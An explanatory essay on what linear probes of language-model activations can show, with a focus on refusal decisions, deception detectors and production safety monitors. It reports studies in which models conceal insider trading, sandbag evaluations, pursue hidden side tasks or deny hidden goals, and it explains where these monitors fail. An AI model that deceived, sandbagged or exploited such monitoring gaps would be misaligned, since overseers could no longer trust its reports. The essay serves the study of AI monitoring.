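# When a linear probe reading should count as what a language model decided

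## What a linear probe measures and what it means for a model to decide

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. Alain and Bengio named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers that take measurements at many places in a network without disturbing it. In their framing, a probe tests whether a given part of the model contains any information about some factor.

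Researchers now use probes to support more ambitious claims about language models, such as that a model has recognised a request as harmful, is deceiving its user, or is about to refuse. The last is a claim about a decision, and an accurate probe reading is not enough to establish it. A probe can give an accurate score from activations that play no part in what the model does next, just as a thermometer gives the temperature of a room whether or not the heating responds to it.

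### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a stack of layers then revises these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in terms of a residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token during training. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

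h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h₀ is the embedding, and each bracket holds what the two parts of one layer add. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

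The vectors are large, with hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in big ones, so a stream can hold many pieces of information at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. The stream can therefore contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses but that a probe can still find.

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to get into a neighbour's house while the family is away, and the model replies, "I can't help with that." If the prompt is 20 tokens long and the model has 32 layers, the model computes 640 layer outputs before the first word of its reply, and a probe reading uses one of them. A common choice is the vector at the last prompt token. Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so this is the only prompt position with access to the whole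 request, and the model computes the first word of its reply there. *Intention Collapse* (2026) defines an "intention state" at this point, after the model has processed the prompt and before it has selected any token. The paper uses the name as a technical term, but "pre-generation activation" is more neutral, because it is disputed whether the vector contains anything like an intention.

### Building a probe

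To build a probe for refusal, a researcher runs the model on, say, a thousand requests and stores the vector h at the chosen layer and position for each one. The researcher then labels each request either by whether it is harmful or by whether the model refused it. Much of the trouble with probes starts at this step, because a well-trained chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. The two sets of labels therefore nearly coincide, and a probe trained on one will look much like a probe trained on the other.

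The probe itself is a list of weights w, one for each coordinate of h. Its reading is the weighted sum

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

where d is the length of the vector, and a high value counts as "refuse".

There are two common ways to find the weights. Logistic regression adds a constant c to the sum and passes the result through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and c until the correct labels come out as probable as possible. The mean-difference method needs no such search. The researcher averages the activations for the refused requests, averages those for the answered ones, and subtracts:

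w = μ(refused) − μ(answered)

The result is a direction in activation space that points from the typical answered request to the typical refused one. It does not account for how widely the activations vary within each group. This is one reason the direction that best predicts a concept can differ from the one that best changes it, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

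Linear probes use a weighted sum, even though a more flexible classifier might score higher. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses logistic probes to detect errors, gives the usual reason: a flexible classifier could succeed by learning a complicated boundary that corresponds to no direction in the residual stream, so its success would reflect what the classifier learned rather than what the model represents. The model's architecture provides another reason. Its components read the stream through linear operations, and the scores for the next token are a linear function of the final vector. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) concludes that at the step where the model selects an action, information can affect the action only to the extent that it is linearly exposed. A linear probe is therefore a sensible way to find information the model could use, although the same paper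 notes that its definition does not presuppose that the model does use it.

Researchers test a probe on requests outside its training set and often report the result as an AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

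A probe can score well even on a network that has not learned or decided anything. When Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Barez and colleagues list other ways a probe can succeed without reading anything the model relies on. The probe may pick up a confound, a feature that merely accompanies the target in the training data, or it may read the right property while later layers ignore it.

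For this reason researchers also intervene on the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v, replacing h with h + αv. Ablation removes a direction. If u is that direction scaled to length 1, ablation replaces h with h − (h·u)u, which has no component along u. An intervention's flip rate is the share of cases in which it changes the model's answer or action.

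### What a high reading might report

Suppose that a refusal probe gives the burglary request a high score. At least four different states of affairs would produce that number.

The vector may register that the request is harmful. This is recognition of a property of the input, and it doesn't determine what the model will do. In principle, a model can recognize that a question is improper and answer it anyway, as a person can. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) separated recognition from decision in Qwen3-8B, which followed a group conversation and had to choose at each point whether to speak or stay silent. One probe tested for the kind of gap in the conversation, such as a factual error or an undefined concept, and another tested for the choice. The kind of gap was most readable before the model began to reason, and became less readable as the reasoning went on. The probe for the choice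 had an AUROC of 0.664 before the reasoning, hardly better than the 0.631 of a baseline that used only the text of the conversation, and 0.976 afterwards. When the same model was trained to choose immediately, without reasoning, a probe at the prompt reached 0.997. So a probe at the same position in the same architecture can read the choice in one version of a model and little more than the situation in another.

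A high score may instead reflect a disposition, meaning the probability that the model will refuse. Language models usually choose tokens at random according to the probabilities they compute, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely tokens. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Responses were labelled as refusal, partial help or compliance, and between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, did not get the same label every time. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones.

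Some of that variation is measurement noise. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest token, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the AI judge that assigned the labels. But the copyright prompt was the same in all twenty runs, so the activation at its last token was also the same, apart from rounding. That activation could encode at most the probability of refusal, so no probe at that position could have predicted which runs would end in refusal. The distinction hardly matters for a request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000, and the burglary request may well be of that kind.

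A commitment is stronger than a disposition. It is a state that settles the action, so nothing the model computes afterward will change it. The literature mostly defines commitment by stability over a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Researchers cut the reasoning off at various points, force an immediate answer, and see when the answer stops changing. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this with a model that moves through a small maze, and placed commitment at the earliest point after which the preferred move no longer changes. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes of preference. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look instead for the single sentence that most increases the model's confidence.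 *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule for problems with a known solution. It requires every forced answer from the commitment point on to be correct, so an early right answer followed by a wrong one does not count.

These definitions establish that the matter is settled by some point, but they don't identify the internal state that settles it, which a probe would have to read. We can call that state, if it exists, the operative decision. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to specifying one. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, it requires that a goal exist before the action begins, that the model can carry it out by different means, and that it persist until the action is done. In a coding model, the researchers found 122 attention heads (the separate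 units that make up an attention layer) whose combined output met the first two conditions fairly well. They recorded that output three tokens before the model began a step of a program and inserted it as the model processed a program in another language. The model then carried out the same operation, in the new language's syntax, about 87% of the time. The third condition was harder to meet. The encoding remained visible while the model wrote the code, but a transformer has too few layers to pass one state along through a long run of tokens. The researchers propose that the model instead works out its goal repeatedly from the prompt and what it has written so far.

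The last possibility is that the score reflects text already on the page. A probe that reads the activations just after "I can't help with that" will score high for refusal, but a person could learn as much by reading the sentence. This is harder to notice with a chain of thought. If the model has written that the request would assist a burglary and that it ought to decline, a probe at the end of the reasoning may just recover those words. Mendi and Bent warn about this, and the warning applies to their own 0.976, which comes from that position. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) checked for the problem directly, in a case where a model weighs walking against driving. When the 25 tokens on each side contained "walk" but not "drive", the readout from the activations was "walk" in 12 cases out of 13. But most of the windows contained both words, and in those the readout often went against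 what the text and the model's eventual answer would suggest, so text recovery could not explain all the readings.

A reading can also look like a decision when it mostly reflects the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the token just before it named a wrong candidate for the first time. They trained two small readers on the same vectors, one to predict the candidate about to appear and one to predict the model's final answer. The reader for the upcoming candidate was right 96.6% of the time, while the reader for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%. Accuracy for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion and rose to 85.7% one token before. A reader trained only on final answers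 could easily have been mistaken for a detector of decisions, although most of its success came from the next word. This pattern is not general, since they also report a different model, task and reader for which the final answer was by far the easier of the two to read.

### A cue, a decision and a misleading probe

A toy model shows how a probe's reading can differ from what the model decides. Its hidden state has only two coordinates, (a, b). The first, a, is a cue that measures how much the request sounds like a burglary. Only b determines the output, and the model refuses if b is positive and complies if b is negative.

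In the training data, refused requests all have (a, b) = (3, 1) and answered ones have (−3, −1), so a and b always agree in sign. The difference between the means is (6, 2), which has the same direction as (3, 1), so the probe's score is 3a + b. Logistic regression would find the same direction here. The probe has a perfect AUROC of 1 on the training data.

Suppose a novelist asks how the burglar in a story might get into the house. The request sounds like the others, so a = 3, but this time b = −1. The model helps, even though the score is 9 − 1 = 8, which strongly indicates "refuse".

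| State (a, b) | Occurs in training | Probe score 3a + b | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | yes | 10 | refuses |
| (−3, −1) | yes | −10 | complies |
| (3, −1) | no | 8 | complies |
| (−3, 1) | no | −8 | refuses |

If all four kinds of request are equally common, the AUROC drops to 0.75. On the two new kinds alone, it is 0, because the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

A careful researcher might have tried steering before trusting the probe. Scaled to length 1, the probe's direction is (3, 1)/√10, or about (0.95, 0.32). Moving the novelist's request a distance s in this direction raises b from −1 to −1 + s/√10. Once s exceeds √10 ≈ 3.2, b turns positive and the model switches to refusing. The probe therefore passes a causal test, even though the cue supplied 90% of its score on the training data.

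Steering along the probe's direction flips the output because that direction contains a little of b, so a large enough push changes b enough to matter. The push in this case is as long as the original vector, and by the time the output flips it has raised the cue to 6, twice the largest value in the training data. Steering along b alone would have needed a distance of just over 1, and steering along a alone would never have worked, so comparing the directions would have shown that the probe's direction does not isolate b. Ablation is also hard to interpret. Removing the probe's direction from the novelist's request turns (3, −1) into (0.6, −1.8), and the model still complies, with b further from zero than before. Removing it from an ordinary refused request turns (3, 1) into (0, 0), which removes both the decision and the cue.

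Real probes seem to be mixtures of this sort too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features. The researchers ranked these features in two ways, by how heavily a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Ablating features that were important to both the probe and the model flipped the answer far more often than ablating the same number of features important only to the probe, or the same number chosen at random. The model's output stayed coherent throughout. In terms of the toy example, the probe put weight on both something like b and something like a, and its accuracy did not show how much it put on each.

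Researchers draw three conclusions from cases like these. One is that a reading is good enough if it reliably predicts what the model will do, whether or not the activations behind it help produce the behaviour. Another is that a reading shows a decision only if the model acts on what the probe reads. The third is that there may be no single decision to read, because the model may spread the choice over many components or work it out again at every token.

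## The view that reliable prediction is enough

Someone who wants a warning that a model is lying does not need to know how the model came to lie. A falling barometer is good evidence of an approaching storm even though it does not cause the storm. Low air pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand would not change the weather, but the barometer is still useful for predicting it. People who use probes as detectors apply the same reasoning. They need a probe's reading to correlate with the behaviour, but not to cause it.

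On this view, a failed steering experiment does not refute the claim that a probe predicts a model's answers. In the toy model of the burglary requests, steering along the cue could never change an answer, yet the cue sorted the training requests perfectly. The experiment would disprove a claim that the cue causes refusal, but testing whether the cue predicts refusal requires scoring new requests and counting the errors. Similarly, in *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ask for different evidence for claims about behaviour and claims about causal mechanisms, and they don't hold every paper to the standard for the strongest claim.

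A probe can predict well even when it reads a different model from the one that acted. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, replayed records of agents running on Google's Gemini through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the second model's activations. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It had no access to Gemini's internals, so it cannot have read a decision that Gemini made. It must have relied on what GLM computed while processing the record of Gemini's actions.

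A further, practical argument is that companies and regulators mainly want to prevent harmful acts, whatever the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. A detector that responds to something merely correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour, can still help an audit because auditors will combine it with other evidence.

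### The Apollo deception probes

The standard example is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on two datasets. In Instructed-Pairs, an instruction to be honest or deceptive precedes a simple factual statement. Roleplaying contains honest and deceptive responses to short invented scenarios.

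*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes the probe as a logistic regression on residual-stream activations. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the method, they cut off the last five words of each factual statement and trained on the five tokens before the cut. The statement is usually not yet true or false at that point, so the probe has to pick up a difference that the instruction makes. In use, the probe averages its scores over every token of a reply. The reading therefore describes a reply the model has already written, so it is adequate for an alarm but a poor candidate for a decision that came before the reply.

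Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic situations. In one, the model plays a stock trader who has acted on an inside tip and conceals this from a manager. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the situation.

An alarm also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs to produce false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat replies, and reported that the probe then caught at least 95% of the deceptive ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code pooled the tokens of all the ordinary replies and chose the score that 1% of tokens exceeded, but the method as described averages the scores within each reply and needs the threshold that 1% of those averages exceed. Correcting this lowered detection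 on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%. It didn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves noted that thresholds were unstable, and that a small change such as using a different layer could greatly alter the detection rate.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warned that their probes may respond partly to deception as a topic. A scenario about insider trading involves secrecy throughout, so the scenario as well as the reply may raise the score. They concluded that the probes' performance was promising for monitoring but insufficient as a robust defence against deception. Gupta and colleagues later found that honest texts can trigger these probes.

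### How many alarms are true

When deceptive replies are rare, most of the replies a probe flags can be honest, even if its false positive rate is only 1%. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive and the probe detects 95% of deceptive replies. Among a million replies, 100 are deceptive, and the probe detects 95 of them. The other 999,900 are honest, and the probe wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged replies, or about 0.9%, are deceptive.

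In general, if b is the share of replies that are deceptive, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are true = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

The false positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate, as the same million replies show under other assumptions:

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Deceptive replies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
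|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 73.2% | 1% | 73 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The second row uses the corrected figure for the Apollo probe. The correction barely changes how much anyone should trust an alarm, but it raises the number of undetected deceptive replies from four or five to 27.

The alarm is still informative. It raises the odds of deception about 95-fold, from 1:9,999 to about 1:105, and few other signals that take so little compute would do as much. Deception remains unlikely after an alarm because the odds were so low to begin with. Nobody knows the true rate of deception in ordinary use, but rates near 1 in 10,000 do occur for other kinds of misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a forecast, based on simulated conversations, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate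 the company's harassment policy.

A high AUROC gives little protection against this problem, because it averages over all thresholds, while a monitor of rare events has to work at the strictest ones. For example, the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

### Probes in commercial use

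If more than 99% of alarms are false, a company can't block every reply that raises one. It can use the alarms to choose which conversations get a second check that takes more computation, and the AI companies that have published details do this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the Claude model's activations throughout every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate language model reads the text, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight.

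In a month-long trial, Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting its verdicts affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic for a second reading, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Only about 0.9% of the exchanges sent on were therefore flagged, which happens to match the share of true alarms in the worked example. A mistaken first alarm does little harm, because it only triggers the second reading. The probe also adds little computation, since the model has already computed the activations. For an open model of 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

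Each training label covers a whole exchange and marks whether it contains harmful content that calls for a refusal, so the probe's score estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. The labels do not record what Claude recognised or decided, and the system does not require that information. Because the probe has to work before the reply is finished, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm, and gave most weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm.

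Google DeepMind's probes do a similar job for cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their findings informed the probes now running in the public versions of Gemini. Because attacks are rare, they chose a threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A plain linear probe that averaged over all the tokens missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, presumably because a short request barely affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Their best probes are nonlinear. They pass each activation through a small neural network and look for the highest-scoring stretch of text. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where one of these probes gave the least certain scores, the pair had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error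 were wide.

OpenAI calls its version "activation classifiers". It added them to two of the three GPT-5.6 models for sensitive domains, and says they monitor the model and stop unsafe answers while it is still writing. OpenAI's claim, like those of the other two companies, is about the content of the exchange. These companies have mostly used probes for an easier task than reading decisions, so the widespread use of probes at leading laboratories is not strong evidence that probes can read decisions.

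### Whether the probe beats a reader of the transcript

A deception probe's accuracy might come from information that anyone could find in the transcript. Researchers check this by giving the transcript to a language model, asking it to judge whether there is deception, and comparing its accuracy with the probe's. If the language model does as well, the probe may still be useful because it takes less compute, but its accuracy is no reason to think that it detects anything that isn't in the text.

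Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, states the principle behind this test. A monitor can answer only the questions that its input has enough information to answer, so access to activations can help only where the transcript leaves the answer open. This assumes an ideal reader of the transcript. Real readers miss things, so a probe may do better than they do even on questions that the transcript answers. Denamganaï also points out that the deception in the Apollo tests is visible in the text, so those tests could not show that a probe has much advantage over a good reader. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, measured how much a text monitor improved when it also received a probe's scores, and found weak but encouraging gains.

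The best probes detect misuse almost as well as models that read the text. On Kramár and colleagues' weighted error measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% as a text reader, the best probe trained only on short prompts scored 2.50%, and the plain linear probe scored 6.18%. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe did almost as well as a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and that the two together did better than either alone. The probe's scores also agreed less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues infer that the probe uses complementary signals, which is plausible, but those signals need not be hidden from a text reader. A probe relies on how the monitored model processes the conversation, and two models that read the same text can make different mistakes.

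Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results for deception probes in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the model contradicted something it had grounds to believe, then tested them on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena benchmark and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions.

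Those gaps are small, but they widen at the strict thresholds that matter for rare events. At a 1% false positive rate, one of the probes on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3. The comparison was not quite even, because the text monitors saw neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning, while activations can carry traces of anything in the agent's context. But the steps before the agent turned to its side task counted as negatives, so a probe that only detected a hidden instruction would have raised false alarms there. Hollinsworth and colleagues still expect false positives to be a problem in real use. The probes with the clearest advantage were not strictly linear, though a set of linear probes came within 0.05 of them on most of the larger models.

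In their most interesting test, a reader could not tell from the text which model was lying. They had two fine-tuned models deny the same hidden goal, which only one of them had, so the same denial was a lie from one and honest from the other. With the reasoning removed, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It must have used some difference between the models that the transcript did not show.

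A simpler method can also find that difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each of eight such models whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to the admitting and the denying reply. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. Someone reading only the text could not have told the lies from the honest denials, but someone with access to the model's output probabilities could have done so about as well as the probe.

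Earlier results were much worse. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark on which detectors often failed to carry over from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies that a detector correctly clears, for which guessing gives 0.5. The Apollo probe scored 0.52, a probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" scored 0.65, and a language model that could read the chain of thought scored 0.82. Part of that last score is an artefact, since the researchers had kept only lies for which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues reused seven of these models and got far better results from their larger training set. Deception probes can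 therefore pass the text-baseline test, though so far this has taken much more training data, and often more than a linear probe. (Whether the labels in any of these studies really mark deception is a further dispute.)

### What an alarm entitles someone to say

People who hold this view can conclude from a firing probe only that the case resembles past cases of the behaviour in whatever respects the probe weighs, not that the model decided to deceive. Several of the detectors above support only this weaker conclusion. The *AgentDecept* probe took its reading from a model that had not acted, and the Hollinsworth probes took theirs from answers to a question asked after the action. Their alarms were useful, but none of these probes could detect the choice as the model made it.

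For triage, resemblance may be enough. A reviewer with time for 100 conversations out of a million should read the 100 with the highest scores, and doesn't need a theory of why they scored high. If some turn out to be harmless stories about fraud, the reviewer loses only a few minutes.

Predictive reliability is a less useful standard when nobody can check the outcome. A researcher can test a refusal probe by comparing its score with what the model then does and counting the errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) lists "emotion probes" among the methods of its model welfare assessment, but there is no agreed event that an emotion probe should predict. The case for using one therefore has to rest on something other than its record of predictions.

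The limit also matters for safety arguments, in which a developer tries to show that a model is fit to release. Cooney and colleagues contrast the weak hope with a "strong hope" that detectors could support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a particular goal. Detecting a correlate of lying is not enough, because a model that believes it has the goal might deny it without showing the correlate. Cooney and colleagues think the strong hope is far beyond current methods but the weak hope is still plausible.

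## The view that the model must act on what the probe reads

Many researchers and philosophers take "the model decided to refuse" to mean that the refusal depended on some internal state, so that the model would have answered if that state had been different. A probe's accuracy is no evidence of such dependence, as the cue in the toy model showed. Similarly, if a poker player's hand shakes before every bluff, an opponent can use the shaking to predict the bluffs. But the shaking is not the decision to bluff, because the player would bluff just as often with a steady hand.

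The argument is persuasive because activations contain a lot of information that the model does not need. Two lines of experiment showed that a probe can easily read information the model does not use.

### Probes that learn random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe finds the answer in the activations or learns the task itself. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these assignments, because the researchers invented them.

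A probe can learn them all the same. The activation reveals which word it came from, so the probe can memorise a tag for each word in training and repeat it when the word turns up in a test sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore judged probes by their selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have reached most of its accuracy on real parts of speech by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points.

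Linear probes can memorise too, as the 71.2% shows. With d coordinates and a constant, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labels on up to d + 1 examples, barring coincidences in how the examples lie. A refusal probe trained on 1,000 requests, using vectors with 4,096 coordinates, could therefore fit random labels perfectly. Testing on new requests exposes this only if they have little in common with the old ones. If both sets contain many requests about burglary and gardening, a probe can do well by memorising topics. A suitable control is to choose a random label for each topic and give it to every request on that topic. If a probe can predict these labels nearly as well as real refusals, most of its accuracy on refusals could come from topic.

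Researchers still use controls of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought would help the model solve a task when inserted into another run. States early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state came. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

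Low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. The random tags depend only on the word, and the activations contain the word, so a good score may just mean that the word is easy to read from them.

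Even perfect selectivity would not show that the model uses the property.

### Removing a property to see whether the model needs it

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from the activations and checking whether the model performed worse. The study used BERT, a transformer that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it, and tested six properties of words, such as part of speech and whether a word begins a phrase.

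They first trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's final vectors, then removed the directions it used from those vectors. The property might still be readable along other directions, so they trained another classifier on what remained of the vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no classifier did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the resulting vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

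Deleting anything from a vector may do damage, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the property mattered. Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. In another control, they gave BERT the correct label back, retrained the layers after the deletion, and checked whether accuracy recovered. If it did, the missing property was enough to explain the loss.

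Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
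| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Grammatical dependency was the hardest of the six properties for a probe to predict, and removing it harmed BERT's word predictions the most. Across all six, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to word prediction was close to zero.

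That correlation is weak evidence, though it is often what people remember from the paper. With six properties, a rank correlation must reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear example is enough to show that a model may not use a property that a probe can read. Even that example holds only for one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than random removal did.

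The deletion method was also crude. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original method with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, the original did less damage than random removal, which by Elazar and colleagues' standard means there was no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with the newer methods. Mean projection, which needs less compute than LEACE, removes the differences between class averages. For a yes-or-no property such as refusal, that means ablating one direction, the mean difference.

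### What philosophers require of a representation

Philosophers of cognitive science had long held that a state represents something only if it plays a role in how the system works. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned this idea into tests that researchers could run with probes. On Harding's account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

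A successful probe is enough to establish information. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss, which measures how badly its probabilities fit the true labels, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. Subtracting the loss from H(Z) therefore gives a minimum for the information. If a model refuses half of all requests, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a refusal probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about refusal.

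To establish use, a researcher has to reduce the information about the property, leave everything else alone, and see the model's output get worse "in an expected way". Harding gives the example of a model continuing "the man with the children". If it normally gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, then removing the information about singular and plural should bring both close to 50%. If the model switched to "was" instead, its performance might fall, but this would not be evidence that it had used the information about singular and plural.

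For the burglary request, the test would be whether removing the refusal information makes the model's choice between refusing and complying uncertain, while the model still writes good English and still represents the request as being about a house. A model that produces gibberish has also stopped refusing, but not in an expected way. Nobody knows how the model's later layers decode the information, so Harding wants the removal to reduce the information available to every plausible probe, not just the one the researcher trained. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same readings as before. Harding presents these requirements as an ideal that real experiments can approach to different degrees.

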